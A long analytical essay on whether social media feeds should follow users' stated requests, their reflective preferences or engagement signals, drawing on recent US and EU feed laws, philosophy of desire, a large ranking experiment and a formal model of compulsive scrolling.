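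Since July 2025, *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) has required platforms to publish how they assess users' expressed preferences and how much weight these carry beside other signals. Platforms must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its effect on how much users see or engage with content that matches their expressed preferences. A platform can comply while giving requests almost no weight, provided it discloses this. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* credits the Act with limiting rankings that ignore users' preferences, a provision of the March 2024 bill that did not survive.

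The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which published *Better Feeds*, goes further in its *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). Under Section 5, a feed that uses personal data must by default maximise "long-term user value", which the bill defines as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". Platforms must learn these from surveys, settings and other things users tell them rather than from engagement. They must also let users say clearly what types of item to recommend or block, and take "all reasonable steps" to make the feed consistent with what they say. Platforms may not degrade the service for someone who does so, which would cover the missing messages in the Dutch case.

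The default protects reflective preferences and the duty to obey protects stated ones, but the two need not conflict in the three-post example. The woodworker asked for more woodworking and less gossip. The order C-B-A, with her friend's news first, the lesson second and the feud last, is arguably consistent with that request, though it follows it less closely than B-C-A does. Requests usually leave most of a feed unspecified, and under this bill the long-term default would determine the rest. The cases are harder when she asks for exactly what she would later regret.

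Legislators in three states have introduced all or part of the model bill, but it is not law anywhere. The institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* describes an Alabama bill, HB 171, that includes the duty to honour stated preferences and the transparency rules but no long-term default. Illinois senators then introduced the full model, and *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* reports versions in both chambers of Minnesota's legislature.

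New York's SAFE for Kids Act addresses a different worry, that feeds are addictive to children. It bans an "addictive feed" for minors unless a parent consents (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1501*). Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions*, a feed is addictive if it chooses users' posts even partly using information associated with the viewer or her device. A platform may still show a minor specific media that she "expressly and unambiguously requested", or posts from authors, pages and groups she has subscribed to. It may also block or reprioritise these at her request, and answer a specific search.

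A request such as "less celebrity gossip" fits these exceptions badly, since it names no post, author or group. Another exception covers information that the platform does not keep linked to the user and that does not concern her past interactions with posts. A platform could perhaps follow a request about a topic once and then discard it, but a standing request would probably count as information associated with her, much like her clicks. If so, a sixteen-year-old woodworker whose parents have not consented could follow ten joiners but could not leave a standing request about joinery. Lawmakers may have feared that platforms would otherwise call any profile a request. Where an exception does apply, it permits the platform to follow the user's request but does not require it to.

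The New York attorney general published the final SAFE for Kids Act rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*). NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law*) and has asked a federal judge to block the rules before they start (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026).

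California's SB 976 also restricts personalised feeds for minors, with a similar exception for posts and creators that a user has expressly requested. Meta, TikTok and Google asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing it. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Later that month he also refused to suspend the feed provisions while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

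According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected*, Judge Davila held that the ranking systems carry no message of their own and so are not constitutionally protected speech. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he compared a personalised feed to a mirror of users' own interests. This comparison is close to the theory of revealed preference, here used against the companies. A feed ranked by what users ask for would reflect them at least as faithfully. If the ruling survives the appeal, a duty to follow users' requests might therefore be easier to defend in court than it once looked.

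The newest laws for children go further. A California law due to start on 1 January 2027, AB 1709, bars addictive feeds for under-16s, and Google, Meta and TikTok sued over it in November. In a statement quoted in Boston 25 News' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*, TikTok defended "curating content based on user preferences", presumably meaning the preferences it infers. Minnesota's law for under-16s, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, starts on 1 July 2027. It bans feeds based on personal information, but a request made "during the current session" does not count as personal information. A Minnesota child's request about a topic would therefore lapse when she closes the app. The Amsterdam court forbade Meta to let a Dutch user's choice of feed lapse in this way.

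| Measure | Preference it protects | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | Stated, about which ranking system to use | An accessible option | In force |
| Dutch ruling against Meta | The same | Obedience to that one choice, until the user changes it | In effect in the Netherlands; Meta has gone to the Supreme Court |
| Minnesota, 2024 Act | Stated, if considered | Disclosure only | In force |
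| Knight-Georgetown model bill | Reflective by default, stated when the user speaks | A default and obedience | Proposed in several states |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Stated, about particular posts and sources | A default for minors, which parents can change | Due 25 January 2027; under challenge |
| California, SB 976 | The same | The same | Enforceable during the appeal |
| Minnesota, 2026 law for under-16s | Stated, through follows and requests in the current session | A ban on other personalised feeds | Due 1 July 2027 |

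### Aspirations, bad moods and showing off

A woodworker may request lectures on the history of furniture because they sound worthy, and then scroll past every one. This is a real problem if her request is treated as evidence of what she wants, but it matters less if the request is treated as an instruction, because she can withdraw it when she tires of the lectures. It would also be odd to discount every request that doesn't match her behavior, since a person who wants to change her habits has to ask for something she does not yet do.

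Showing off needs an audience, so how much users do it will depend on whether others can see their requests. Few people adjust private settings to impress others, though they may still want to impress themselves. Threads has tested a feature called Dear Algo in which, according to Tech and Social Cohesion, users post their requests in plain language. Someone who posts that she wants to see more about climate may want her followers to read the request as much as she wants to change her feed.

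The objection that requests can be impulsive is harder to dismiss. After a bad evening of election news, a user may ask never to see politics again and then miss something she cares about. Companies are also making requests quicker to submit. Instagram's prototypes include buttons beneath each short video for seeing more or fewer like it, and tapping one may be no more deliberate than the swipe that follows. The claim that requests deserve priority because they are more deliberate than clicks is therefore weaker for these buttons than for a sentence someone has taken the time to write. A platform could ask the user a week later whether she still wants no politics, which would take her only a moment and leave the decision with her. It should not restore politics without telling her because she seemed upset when she made the request.

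### Requests that do harm

A user might ask for posts that mock a former classmate, or for posts about ever stricter diets when she is already ill. The first request is easier to address. Users' authority over their own attention does not entitle them to someone else's humiliation. A request also only reorders posts that have passed the platform's moderation filters, so a platform that removes harassment for everyone does not have to restore it for a user who asks.

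The diets are a harder case, because the posts may be lawful and the main person at risk is the one asking. A strict defender of the user's authority has to let an adult see them. Most people would make an exception for someone in a crisis, but then somebody at the company must decide who is in one. A platform that refuses to show her the diets can still follow her other requests, rather than going back to ranking by whatever keeps her watching.

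Ignoring requests does not make people safe either. Tech and Social Cohesion recounts a case from *Algorithms of Trauma*, a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, in which a Facebook user with health anxiety kept seeing distressing medical posts despite asking for "less of this" more than 100 times. The user was asking for a safer feed than the ranking provided. One case cannot establish how common this is, but it shows that a company cannot assume its inferences protect users better than their requests do.

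### Requests that change nothing

The most damaging objection is that a right to ask is worth little if the ranker gives the request almost no weight, as the same case shows. Suppose the woodworker's request makes up a fifth of the ranking score and predicted engagement the rest. The three posts then stay in the order A-C-B, as if she had said nothing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute complains that people too often choose "hide" or "show more" and see no change.

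A control that does nothing may be worse than no control, because it can make people feel heard when their requests have no effect. Ekstrand and Willemsen wondered whether Twitter's users would have accepted its filtered timeline more readily if they had felt the company respected their wishes. Perhaps they would have, but a company can produce that feeling with a button that leaves the ranking unchanged, and the argument from authority requires the ranking to change.

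It is difficult to write into law how much a feed should change when a user asks for less of something. A court can't easily decide how many feuds a user who asked for less of them should still see. Requiring "all reasonable steps" leaves that decision to judges, while a fixed minimum weight would suit some requests and ruin others. Minnesota's requirement that platforms publish experiments seems more modest but may be more useful, because platforms would have to report results. If a platform has to report whether people who asked for less of something saw less of it, outsiders can tell whether the control works without knowing any of the weights.

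Even a ranker that follows every request perfectly needs another way to rank what users don't mention. Many users will never ask for anything, and those who do will leave most of the feed unspecified, as the woodworker did when she forgot to mention her friends. For the rest, the ranker can go back to predicting clicks or, as the model bill would require, try to estimate what users would want if they thought about it.

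## The case for ranking by what users would endorse on reflection

The woodworker's request leaves some things open, and the ranker needs a way to decide them. She may also ask one night for something that, a week later, she will wish she had never seen. A defender of reflective preference would solve both problems by serving what she would endorse if she thought about it. That could mean what she endorses now, when she looks at her own desires and decides which to side with, or what she would endorse if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without mistakes.

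### Wanting not to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how people favor some of their own desires over others. A first-order desire, in his terms, is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. More often, a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks a creature without any is not a person in the full sense.

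He illustrates the idea with addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, but he has sided with refraining, so he can say without contradiction that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

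Someone who only counted doses could not tell these men apart. Similarly, suppose the woodworker is still watching clips about the celebrity feud at half past midnight. She may wish she didn't want the next one, she may have no view, or this may be her favourite hour of the day. The feed records the same forty clips in each case, and a ranker that learns from them will show her more like them.

Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, which applies Frankfurt's distinction to phones, doubts that most users resemble the unwilling addict. It mentions a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74% had tried to spend less time on their phones. But most people also say they want to sleep more, and nobody calls them addicted to staying up. Regret may only show that a person has competing aims. Most people can cut their use by deleting an app or changing a setting, though the essay allows that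 a minority may have lost that control.

This is a fair correction to loose talk of addiction, but the case for reflective preference holds even if the woodworker is not compelled to watch. It is enough that she would rather not want the clips, and that the ranker finds more of them because she watches. She may well be able to resist forty clips in a row, but a feed that offered her four would make it easier.

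Her request for less gossip may express a second-order volition of this kind, or she may just be bored with this feud. She would word the request the same way in either case, so even a ranker that follows requests faithfully cannot always distinguish the ones she has thought about from the ones she hasn't.

### What she would want if she knew more

In a footnote, Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. The economist John Harsanyi set a more demanding standard in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982). He defined a person's manifest preferences as those that show in her behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all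 the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In the later *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi used the terms "actual" and "informed" preferences instead.

Harsanyi was a utilitarian, but he wanted each person to remain the judge of her own good. He therefore corrected her preferences for errors rather than replacing them with someone else's idea of a good life. However, he excluded hostile preferences such as envy and sadism from the social total, even when they were well informed, so a wish to see a former classmate mocked would not count.

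Some philosophers have turned the same idea into a theory of what is good for a person, known as a full-information account. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person vividly and repeatedly brings to mind all the relevant available information. He considered a desire rational if it survived this process. The woodworker might lose interest in the feud after vividly picturing the publicists who staged it.

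Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want, rather than what the informed version would want for herself. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to want clear fluids. The distinction matters for feeds because a woodworker who knew everything would have no use for a lesson on dovetail joints, but might still want her actual self to watch it.

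A user may endorse something now that she would reject if fully informed, or reject something that she would then endorse. The woodworker may endorse spending an hour a night with a charming instructor, unaware that his method will split her boards. She may also be ashamed of loving dance videos because her mother called them frivolous, and lose the shame once she thinks about where it came from. A ranker that follows her present endorsement would keep the instructor and drop the dance videos, while one that could somehow follow her fully informed preferences would do the reverse.

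A theory that corrects people's preferences needs a reason to stop at some point. *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness*, a reply to Harsanyi, argues that the reasoning that took him from actual to informed preferences also leads to the conclusion that happiness is what ultimately matters. A platform that accepted this would rank by the woodworker's predicted mood, whether or not she wanted it to. Harsanyi can resist this conclusion because he corrected preferences in order to respect them, and a well-informed person may still prefer sad news about a friend to a cheerful clip. But a mood score might well be easier to predict than a considered judgement, and an engineering team could start predicting mood instead without noticing the change.

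### Brown's argument from authenticity

Brown starts from Frankfurt's standard, not Harsanyi's, and applies it to feeds in more detail than either of them could have. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person is more authentic when she acts on desires she endorses, which Brown calls volitional alignment, and when she understands herself.
2. Feeds learn mostly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to the desires a person endorses.
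3. Feeds therefore tend to serve desires that their users would disown.
4. Recommendations can also help people understand themselves, but they can mislead people who do not know the reasons for them.
5. Rankers should therefore be controllable, so that users can say what they want to see, and explainable, so that users know why they see what they do.

Brown's example of inauthenticity is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. She can't act on that wish until she forms it, which may happen only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law, so Brown adds self-understanding to Frankfurt's condition. He also thinks people learn who they are as much from friends and relatives as from looking inward. If so, a recommender might also help them learn this.

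Brown supports the claim that feeds serve desires users don't endorse with an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. They let people set screen-time limits on their phones that were hard to override. Though they weren't paid to do so, 78% of participants set limits and kept them until the last weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Many people were evidently using their phones more than they would have chosen in advance.

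The same experiment counts against Brown's claim that behaviour cannot reveal second-order desires. Setting a limit is behaviour, and it showed what people endorsed once they could bind themselves. His claim holds much better for the behaviour that feeds record most, such as watching a video for twelve seconds. A ranker that also learned from time limits, deleted apps and muted accounts would have better evidence of what users endorse, although few people provide such evidence about any particular kind of post.

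Brown also claims, more unusually, that recommendations can help people know themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on an algorithm for knowledge of one's own mind, because this lets the algorithm make up one's mind. His example is a wristband that tells its wearer he is angry. Brown replies that the recommendations only prompted House to ask a question, which she answered herself.

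People risk misunderstanding why they get their recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and cuts down contact with her relatives. But the feed may have picked the posts mainly because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Real users have also had to guess. In 2018, Black Netflix users suspected that the company was tailoring recommendations to their race. Netflix answered that it does not ask about race, but its software could still have found a pattern that correlated with race, and nobody could say which pattern it had used.

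An explanation such as "users like you watched this" would not have helped Farah, because she could not have told from it whether those users were like her in what they watch or where they live. Brown wants explanations to specify the similarity. He concedes that the most complex recommenders are hard to explain, though Instagram's list of inferred topics is a start.

Brown also recognizes that his two recommendations can conflict. If House had chosen every playlist by request, she would probably never have come across the one that made her think. He suggests that rankers keep grouping people by similarity but tell them about the groups, for example by asking a user whether she would like more posts of a kind popular with LGBTQ+ people. She could then still discover something unexpected and decide for herself whether to see more. On a shared family tablet, though, her parents could see the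 question and learn something about her before she was ready to tell them.

Brown's conclusion goes a little further than his premises support. Controls collect stated preferences, which people may not have thought through, so his argument favours controls that prompt people to say what they endorse on reflection. He acknowledges that many users ignore existing controls, but argues that this may not hold for better ones, such as a recommender that users can talk to.

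### Why a second-order desire should win

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are still desires. The woodworker wants to watch the feud and also wishes she did not want to. On Watson's view, that wish is just one more competing desire. She might not care whether it prevails, and she might even have a third-order desire to stop worrying about how she spends her evenings.

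Frankfurt had seen that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever. He answered that a person ends it by committing herself decisively to one desire, after which no further question arises for her. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means that she refuses to go any higher. If the commitment is what counts, then the orders of desire don't matter, and she could just as well commit herself directly to a way of spending the evening.

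Watson holds that valuing something differs from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any value in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be roughly the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. They usually concern what to do and only indirectly which desires to have. R. Jay Wallace takes the related position in *Normativity and the Will* that a desire becomes a person's own when she affirms its end, not the desire itself.

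This changes what a feed designer would ask users. "What would make half an hour here worth your while?" is easier to answer than "Which of your cravings do you approve of?", a strange question that few people would have an answer ready for. Users can also give reasons for their answer to the first question, which is why it should count.

Watson also shows why the preferences people endorse on reflection need not be high-minded. People value eating partly because they enjoy it, and would think it a loss if tasteless capsules replaced meals. The woodworker may likewise judge that some gossip belongs in a good week because it is fun, in which case a ranker that showed her only documentaries would not follow her reflective preference.

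Watson discusses two difficulties with his own account. A strong desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so that the feud seems worth watching only at midnight. What feels like a value can also be left over from upbringing. Watson describes someone who shrinks from divorce out of habit although she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Course notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College include a prompt for students to think of a person who would be freer acting on the desires she wishes she did not have. The dance videos are a mild case, and a more serious one is a man who has grown up believing that his attraction to other men is a sin. He may sincerely want his feed to contain nothing that stirs it, but a ranker that granted this wish as an expression of his true self would be treating the shame others taught him as his own value.

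The level of a desire is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. A considered judgement deserves more weight than a passing impulse when the person can explain why she holds it and still holds it in different moods. The man's request may pass that test. If it does, it deserves respect as his request, but it still gives nobody grounds to say what he really wants.

### Whether a fully informed self could speak for her

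Full-information accounts would deal with inherited shame by adding knowledge until the shame goes away. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could have the knowledge required. A person comparing the lives open to her would need to know what each is like from the inside, and a description is often not enough. Trying the lives one after another does not work, because each affects how the next one feels. Some lives also depend on ignorance of the others. Nobody who remembers a career in Hollywood can experience the life of an Amish woman who knows no alternative. She could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and then recall them all at once, but there is little reason to trust the judgement of someone who has just done that.

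Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds a worry about identity. What a person can appreciate depends on her character, and absorbing so much information would change her character. Her informed self might be a stranger to her, and she could reasonably ask why a stranger's preferences should settle what is good for her. Railton's version helps somewhat, since his informed self gives advice instead of choosing for herself. But an adviser has to care about the right things, and information alone does not guarantee that.

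These objections seem decisive against treating an all-knowing self as the target of a ranking system, but they are much weaker against the ordinary idea that people judge better when they know a little more. The woodworker can learn that she watched nine hours of feuds last month, when she would have guessed two, without having lived every possible life. She will still be the same person afterwards, and she can say whether it bothers her.

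A different objection comes from economics. Many behavioural economists attribute inconsistent choices to bias and try to recover the preferences underneath. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), object that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They see no good reason to believe that such an agent exists.

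In a familiar example, a cafeteria customer takes cake if the cake comes first and fruit if the fruit does. She may know everything about both dishes and reason perfectly well, and still feel more like having whichever one she sees first. In that case the effect of the display is not an error in her reasoning, so correcting errors will not uncover a preference between the two.

Feeds make this problem worse because every feed has an order, so a platform cannot find out what the woodworker would watch if nothing came first. If she prefers the lesson when it is on top and the friend's news when that is on top, there may be no fact about which she truly prefers.

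Ranking by reflective preferences can still be defended when it corrects mistakes that a user would recognise as mistakes. If a thumbnail suggests a reconciliation that the video does not contain, or if she believes she spends twenty minutes a night on the app and actually spends two hours, the platform can tell her, and she can then decide what to do. This does not assume that she has a hidden rational self. When the only question is how to order posts, she may find several orders equally acceptable on reflection, and the platform can use her request to choose among them.

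### Helping her reflect and guessing the result

To learn a user's reflective preferences, a platform can give her information and time to think, ask her a question, and act on her answer. It can also predict, without asking her, what she would say on reflection. Compass, a browser extension by Barua and colleagues, takes the first approach. Some experiments have also asked people for their ideal preferences and ranked content by the answers.

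Guessing what users would endorse on reflection has the advantage of covering people who never answer questions. The guesses can also be checked to some extent. A platform can predict what a thousand users would say after looking back over a month, ask them to look back, and compare their answers with its predictions. Brown also raises the idea of asking a user's friends, with her consent, since friends sometimes know us better than we know ourselves. But claims about what users would want if they knew everything can't be checked this way, because nobody ever knows everything. If a company says its ranking serves those wants, no user can contradict it.

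Helping people reflect also influences what they conclude. A monthly summary could describe the woodworker's nine hours as time spent on celebrity feuds, or as time spent keeping up with what she and her sister talk about. Both descriptions could be true, but they invite different conclusions. Still, she can see that she is being asked a question and can reject the way it is framed, which she can't do if the system predicts her answer without asking.

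The hardest case is when the platform's prediction of what a user would endorse on reflection conflicts with what she asked for. In the three-post example, the woodworker's request doesn't cover her friend's news, so the platform has to guess whether to put it first, and guessing what she would want on reflection seems better than guessing what she would click. If she had asked for only woodworking, putting the news first would go against her instruction. Even if the platform is right that she would later regret missing the news, it should ask her first, as it should with a ban on politics made after a bad evening.

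Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that someone who claims to know what another person's real self wants can ignore or bully the actual person in the name of her freedom. Platforms that live on advertising also have a commercial reason to conclude that the woodworker would, on reflection, want to stay another twenty minutes.

People do sometimes want others to hold them to their better judgement, and they can say so in advance. The woodworker could tell her feed in the afternoon to ignore any request for gossip that she makes after midnight. If she then asks for gossip at half past twelve, the platform can refuse without deciding which of her desires is the real one, because it is following her earlier request over her later one, under a rule that she chose and can cancel the next day.

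### Goals that experts chose

Some proposals for better feeds are based on neither engagement nor users' requests, and people can easily mistake them for attempts to serve reflective preference. The largest test of such feeds so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for six months during and after the 2024 US election. The study randomly assigned each of its 9,386 participants to one of five new rankers or to the platforms' usual ranking.

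| Ranker | What it did | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | The research team |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | The research team |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that break with party stereotypes | Competition with expert judges |
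| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Competition with expert judges |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | Competition with expert judges |

The main aim was to reduce affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party combined with attachment to one's own. It fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankers, a shift that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards each party, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average increase of 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that increase.

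People reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Their scores on a standard well-being questionnaire did not change detectably, and neither did their knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds included extra news.

The final survey was answered by 3,739 people, fewer than half of the sample, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between groups. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so the effects might be larger if phone feeds changed too. The polarization result is small but credible, and it fits earlier experiments of the same kind.

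None of this tests whether the feeds matched what participants would endorse on reflection, because nobody asked them. They agreed to take part in a study but did not choose its aims. Many people might say on reflection that they want to dislike their opponents less. But participants became cooler towards their own party as well as warmer towards the other, and a loyal party member might not endorse feeling cooler towards their own.

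Diverse Approval came closest to consulting users' judgement. It used a language model to guess what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging, but the team did not systematically check the scores against real people's judgements. Such measures can end up measuring the wrong thing. In another part of the project, the team dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it had mostly learned to detect long comments.

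People may endorse a feed that is less pleasant, so the fall in reported experiences does not prove that users would have rejected the new feeds. But the questions covered more than pleasure. They asked whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content that was bad for the world. People would plausibly care about most of these on reflection. The trade-off also differed between rankers. Add News lowered polarization by 0.044 standard deviations and worsened reported experiences by 0.068. The ranker that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarization by nearly as much, 0.042, without significantly worsening reported experiences.

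Designers can defend a less divisive feed on the grounds that political hostility harms other people, and that a platform may limit such hostility for their sake, much as it removes harassment. This is a public argument that the woodworker can dispute as a citizen, and it doesn't depend on what she would want on reflection. This experiment does not support the separate claim that the feed shows what she really wants.

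The effects on use were just as hard to interpret. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. Judged by time alone, the new rankers did well on X but failed on Facebook. The survey index combines all three platforms, so it can't show whether X users in particular were worse off.

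## Can engagement data alone show that users are well served? A model of divided users

A company might run a feed without advertisements and want only to improve the woodworker's evenings. It can't observe how much good a visit does her, but it can measure how long she stays, so it keeps whatever changes make her stay longer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how this policy can fail even when the company has no selfish motive. The paper compares the company to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who emptied it may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host could refill an empty salad bowl with much less worry.

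### Two decision-makers in one user

The model divides a user into two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and cares about what the whole visit is worth. Kleinberg and colleagues use these names from psychology only as labels. Four quantities describe the user and her feed:

- v is the average value to system 2 of a post that it still wants to see.
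- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time a post takes, which economists call her outside option.
- q is the chance, after each post, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.

After every post, the user's system 1 reacts first. If the post appeals to it, she carries on without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides, and she stays only if it wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but she can't leave until a post fails to appeal to system 1.

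A visit therefore has a wanted part and an overrun. She sees one post for certain, a second wanted post with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The average length of the wanted part is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q). The overrun contains at least one post with probability p and at least two with probability p², so its average length is p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p). Together they give:

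Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted post brings her v and costs her W, because she could have been doing something else. Each post in the overrun costs her W and brings her nothing. Over the whole visit:

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and session length and utility are both zero.

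### Longer visits that are worth less

Let W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9. A post she wants is then worth twice as much as what she would otherwise be doing, and she wants ten posts per visit on average. Suppose the company can change only p.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Above about 0.909 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

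The part of the visit she wants is always worth 10. She overruns by one post on average at p = 0.5 and by nine at p = 0.9. At p = 10/11 (about 0.909), the overrun averages ten posts, which cancels the whole gain.

The company sees only the middle column, where a rise from 10 posts to 19 looks like a great success whether or not she is better off. If p had stayed at 0 while q rose to about 0.947, visits would also have averaged 19 posts, but each visit would have been worth 19 to her instead of 1. The feed would have held her interest for longer, whereas in the table it has become more compulsive.

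Some improvements also leave length unchanged. If the company makes every post better, so that v rises from 2 to 3, her utility at p = 0.5 rises from 9 to 19. Her visits still average 11 posts, because v does not appear in the formula for length. The only behavior v affects is whether she visits at all.

Suppose the company tests one small increase in p after another and keeps each one that lengthens visits. As long as her utility is above zero, a slightly higher p makes her stay longer without driving her away, so every test succeeds. Her visits are longest when her utility reaches zero and she gains nothing from them, and one more increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains the familiar case of a user who spends more time on a platform than almost anyone and then deletes the account. Her departure would baffle the company, since all its measurements had been improving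 until she left.

### Longer visits that are worth more

In that example, moreishness adds no value for system 2. But posts that are hard to stop watching are often enjoyable too, and Kleinberg and colleagues work out what happens when value rises with p. Suppose v = 2 + 0.4p, with W and q as before. At p = 0.5 the average visit has 11 posts and a utility of 11, both up from 10. Up to this point, a company that maximised length would also have raised her utility. After it, utility falls while length keeps rising. At p = 0.9 she sees 19 posts and gets a utility of 4.6, and she quits when p passes about 0.93.

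In general, if value rises at a rate k as p increases, utility is highest at p = 1 − √(W(1 − q)/k), provided k is larger than W(1 − q). With k = 0.4, the best p is 0.5. The best feed for her in this case still makes her overrun by one post per visit, so removing every tempting post would leave her slightly worse off.

The model also gives a reason to ask for less of something rather than none. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a random mixture of two kinds of post behaves like a single feed with the average p, q and v. Suppose feuds have a p of 0.95 and woodworking lessons 0.05, and they are otherwise alike. A feed of only feuds would have an average overrun of 19 posts, and the woodworker would not open it. Mixing the two equally lowers p to 0.5 and the average overrun to one post. The overrun rises much faster than the share of compulsive posts in the feed, so she could keep a fair number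 of feuds with little overrun.

Longer visits can be worth less even to a user who has no system 1 and so isn't weak-willed. Suppose a channel spreads the cutting of one joint over several videos when one short video would have been enough. If p = 0, q rises to 0.95 and v falls to 1.4, her visits double to 20 posts but their worth falls from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest visits is worse for the user than the best available feed, it is either more moreish or holds her for longer with less valuable posts.

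They also prove that maximising visit length is nearly harmless if no post is very moreish and all posts are about equally valuable. For example, if p is never above 0.05, all values lie within 0.05 of 2, and visits to the best feed average ten posts, she loses at most about 1.1 units of utility per visit. An app with only woodworking lessons of similar quality might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes feuds, lessons and friends' news probably would not.

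### Training the ranker by holding back

So far the woodworker has decided only whether to come and when to leave. But if she knows that the ranker learns from her, she could skip a feud she would enjoy to see more lessons later. Many people say they do this. In a survey reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), around 47% of participants described clearly adapting their behaviour to influence a recommender, 28% said they did not, and the rest gave ambiguous answers. In the accompanying lab experiment, people behaved differently depending on what the researchers had told them about the algorithm. The survey can't show how often attempts to train a recommender work.

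Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it would take for users to align a ranker with their own interests. In the model, a user's reflective system 2 decides whether to open a post, and her impulsive system 1 decides how long she stays. The ranker maximises the time users spend. Some users get more out of lessons and others more out of feuds, and the ranker has no information about which type it is serving when a session starts.

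Suppose the woodworker spends 20 minutes on a feud once she opens it, and 5 on a lesson. Even if she opens every lesson, the ranker gets more of her time by showing her feuds unless she opens fewer than one in four of them, since a quarter of 20 is 5. Enjoying the lessons more does not change this, so to be shown lessons she has to turn down feuds, including some she would have liked.

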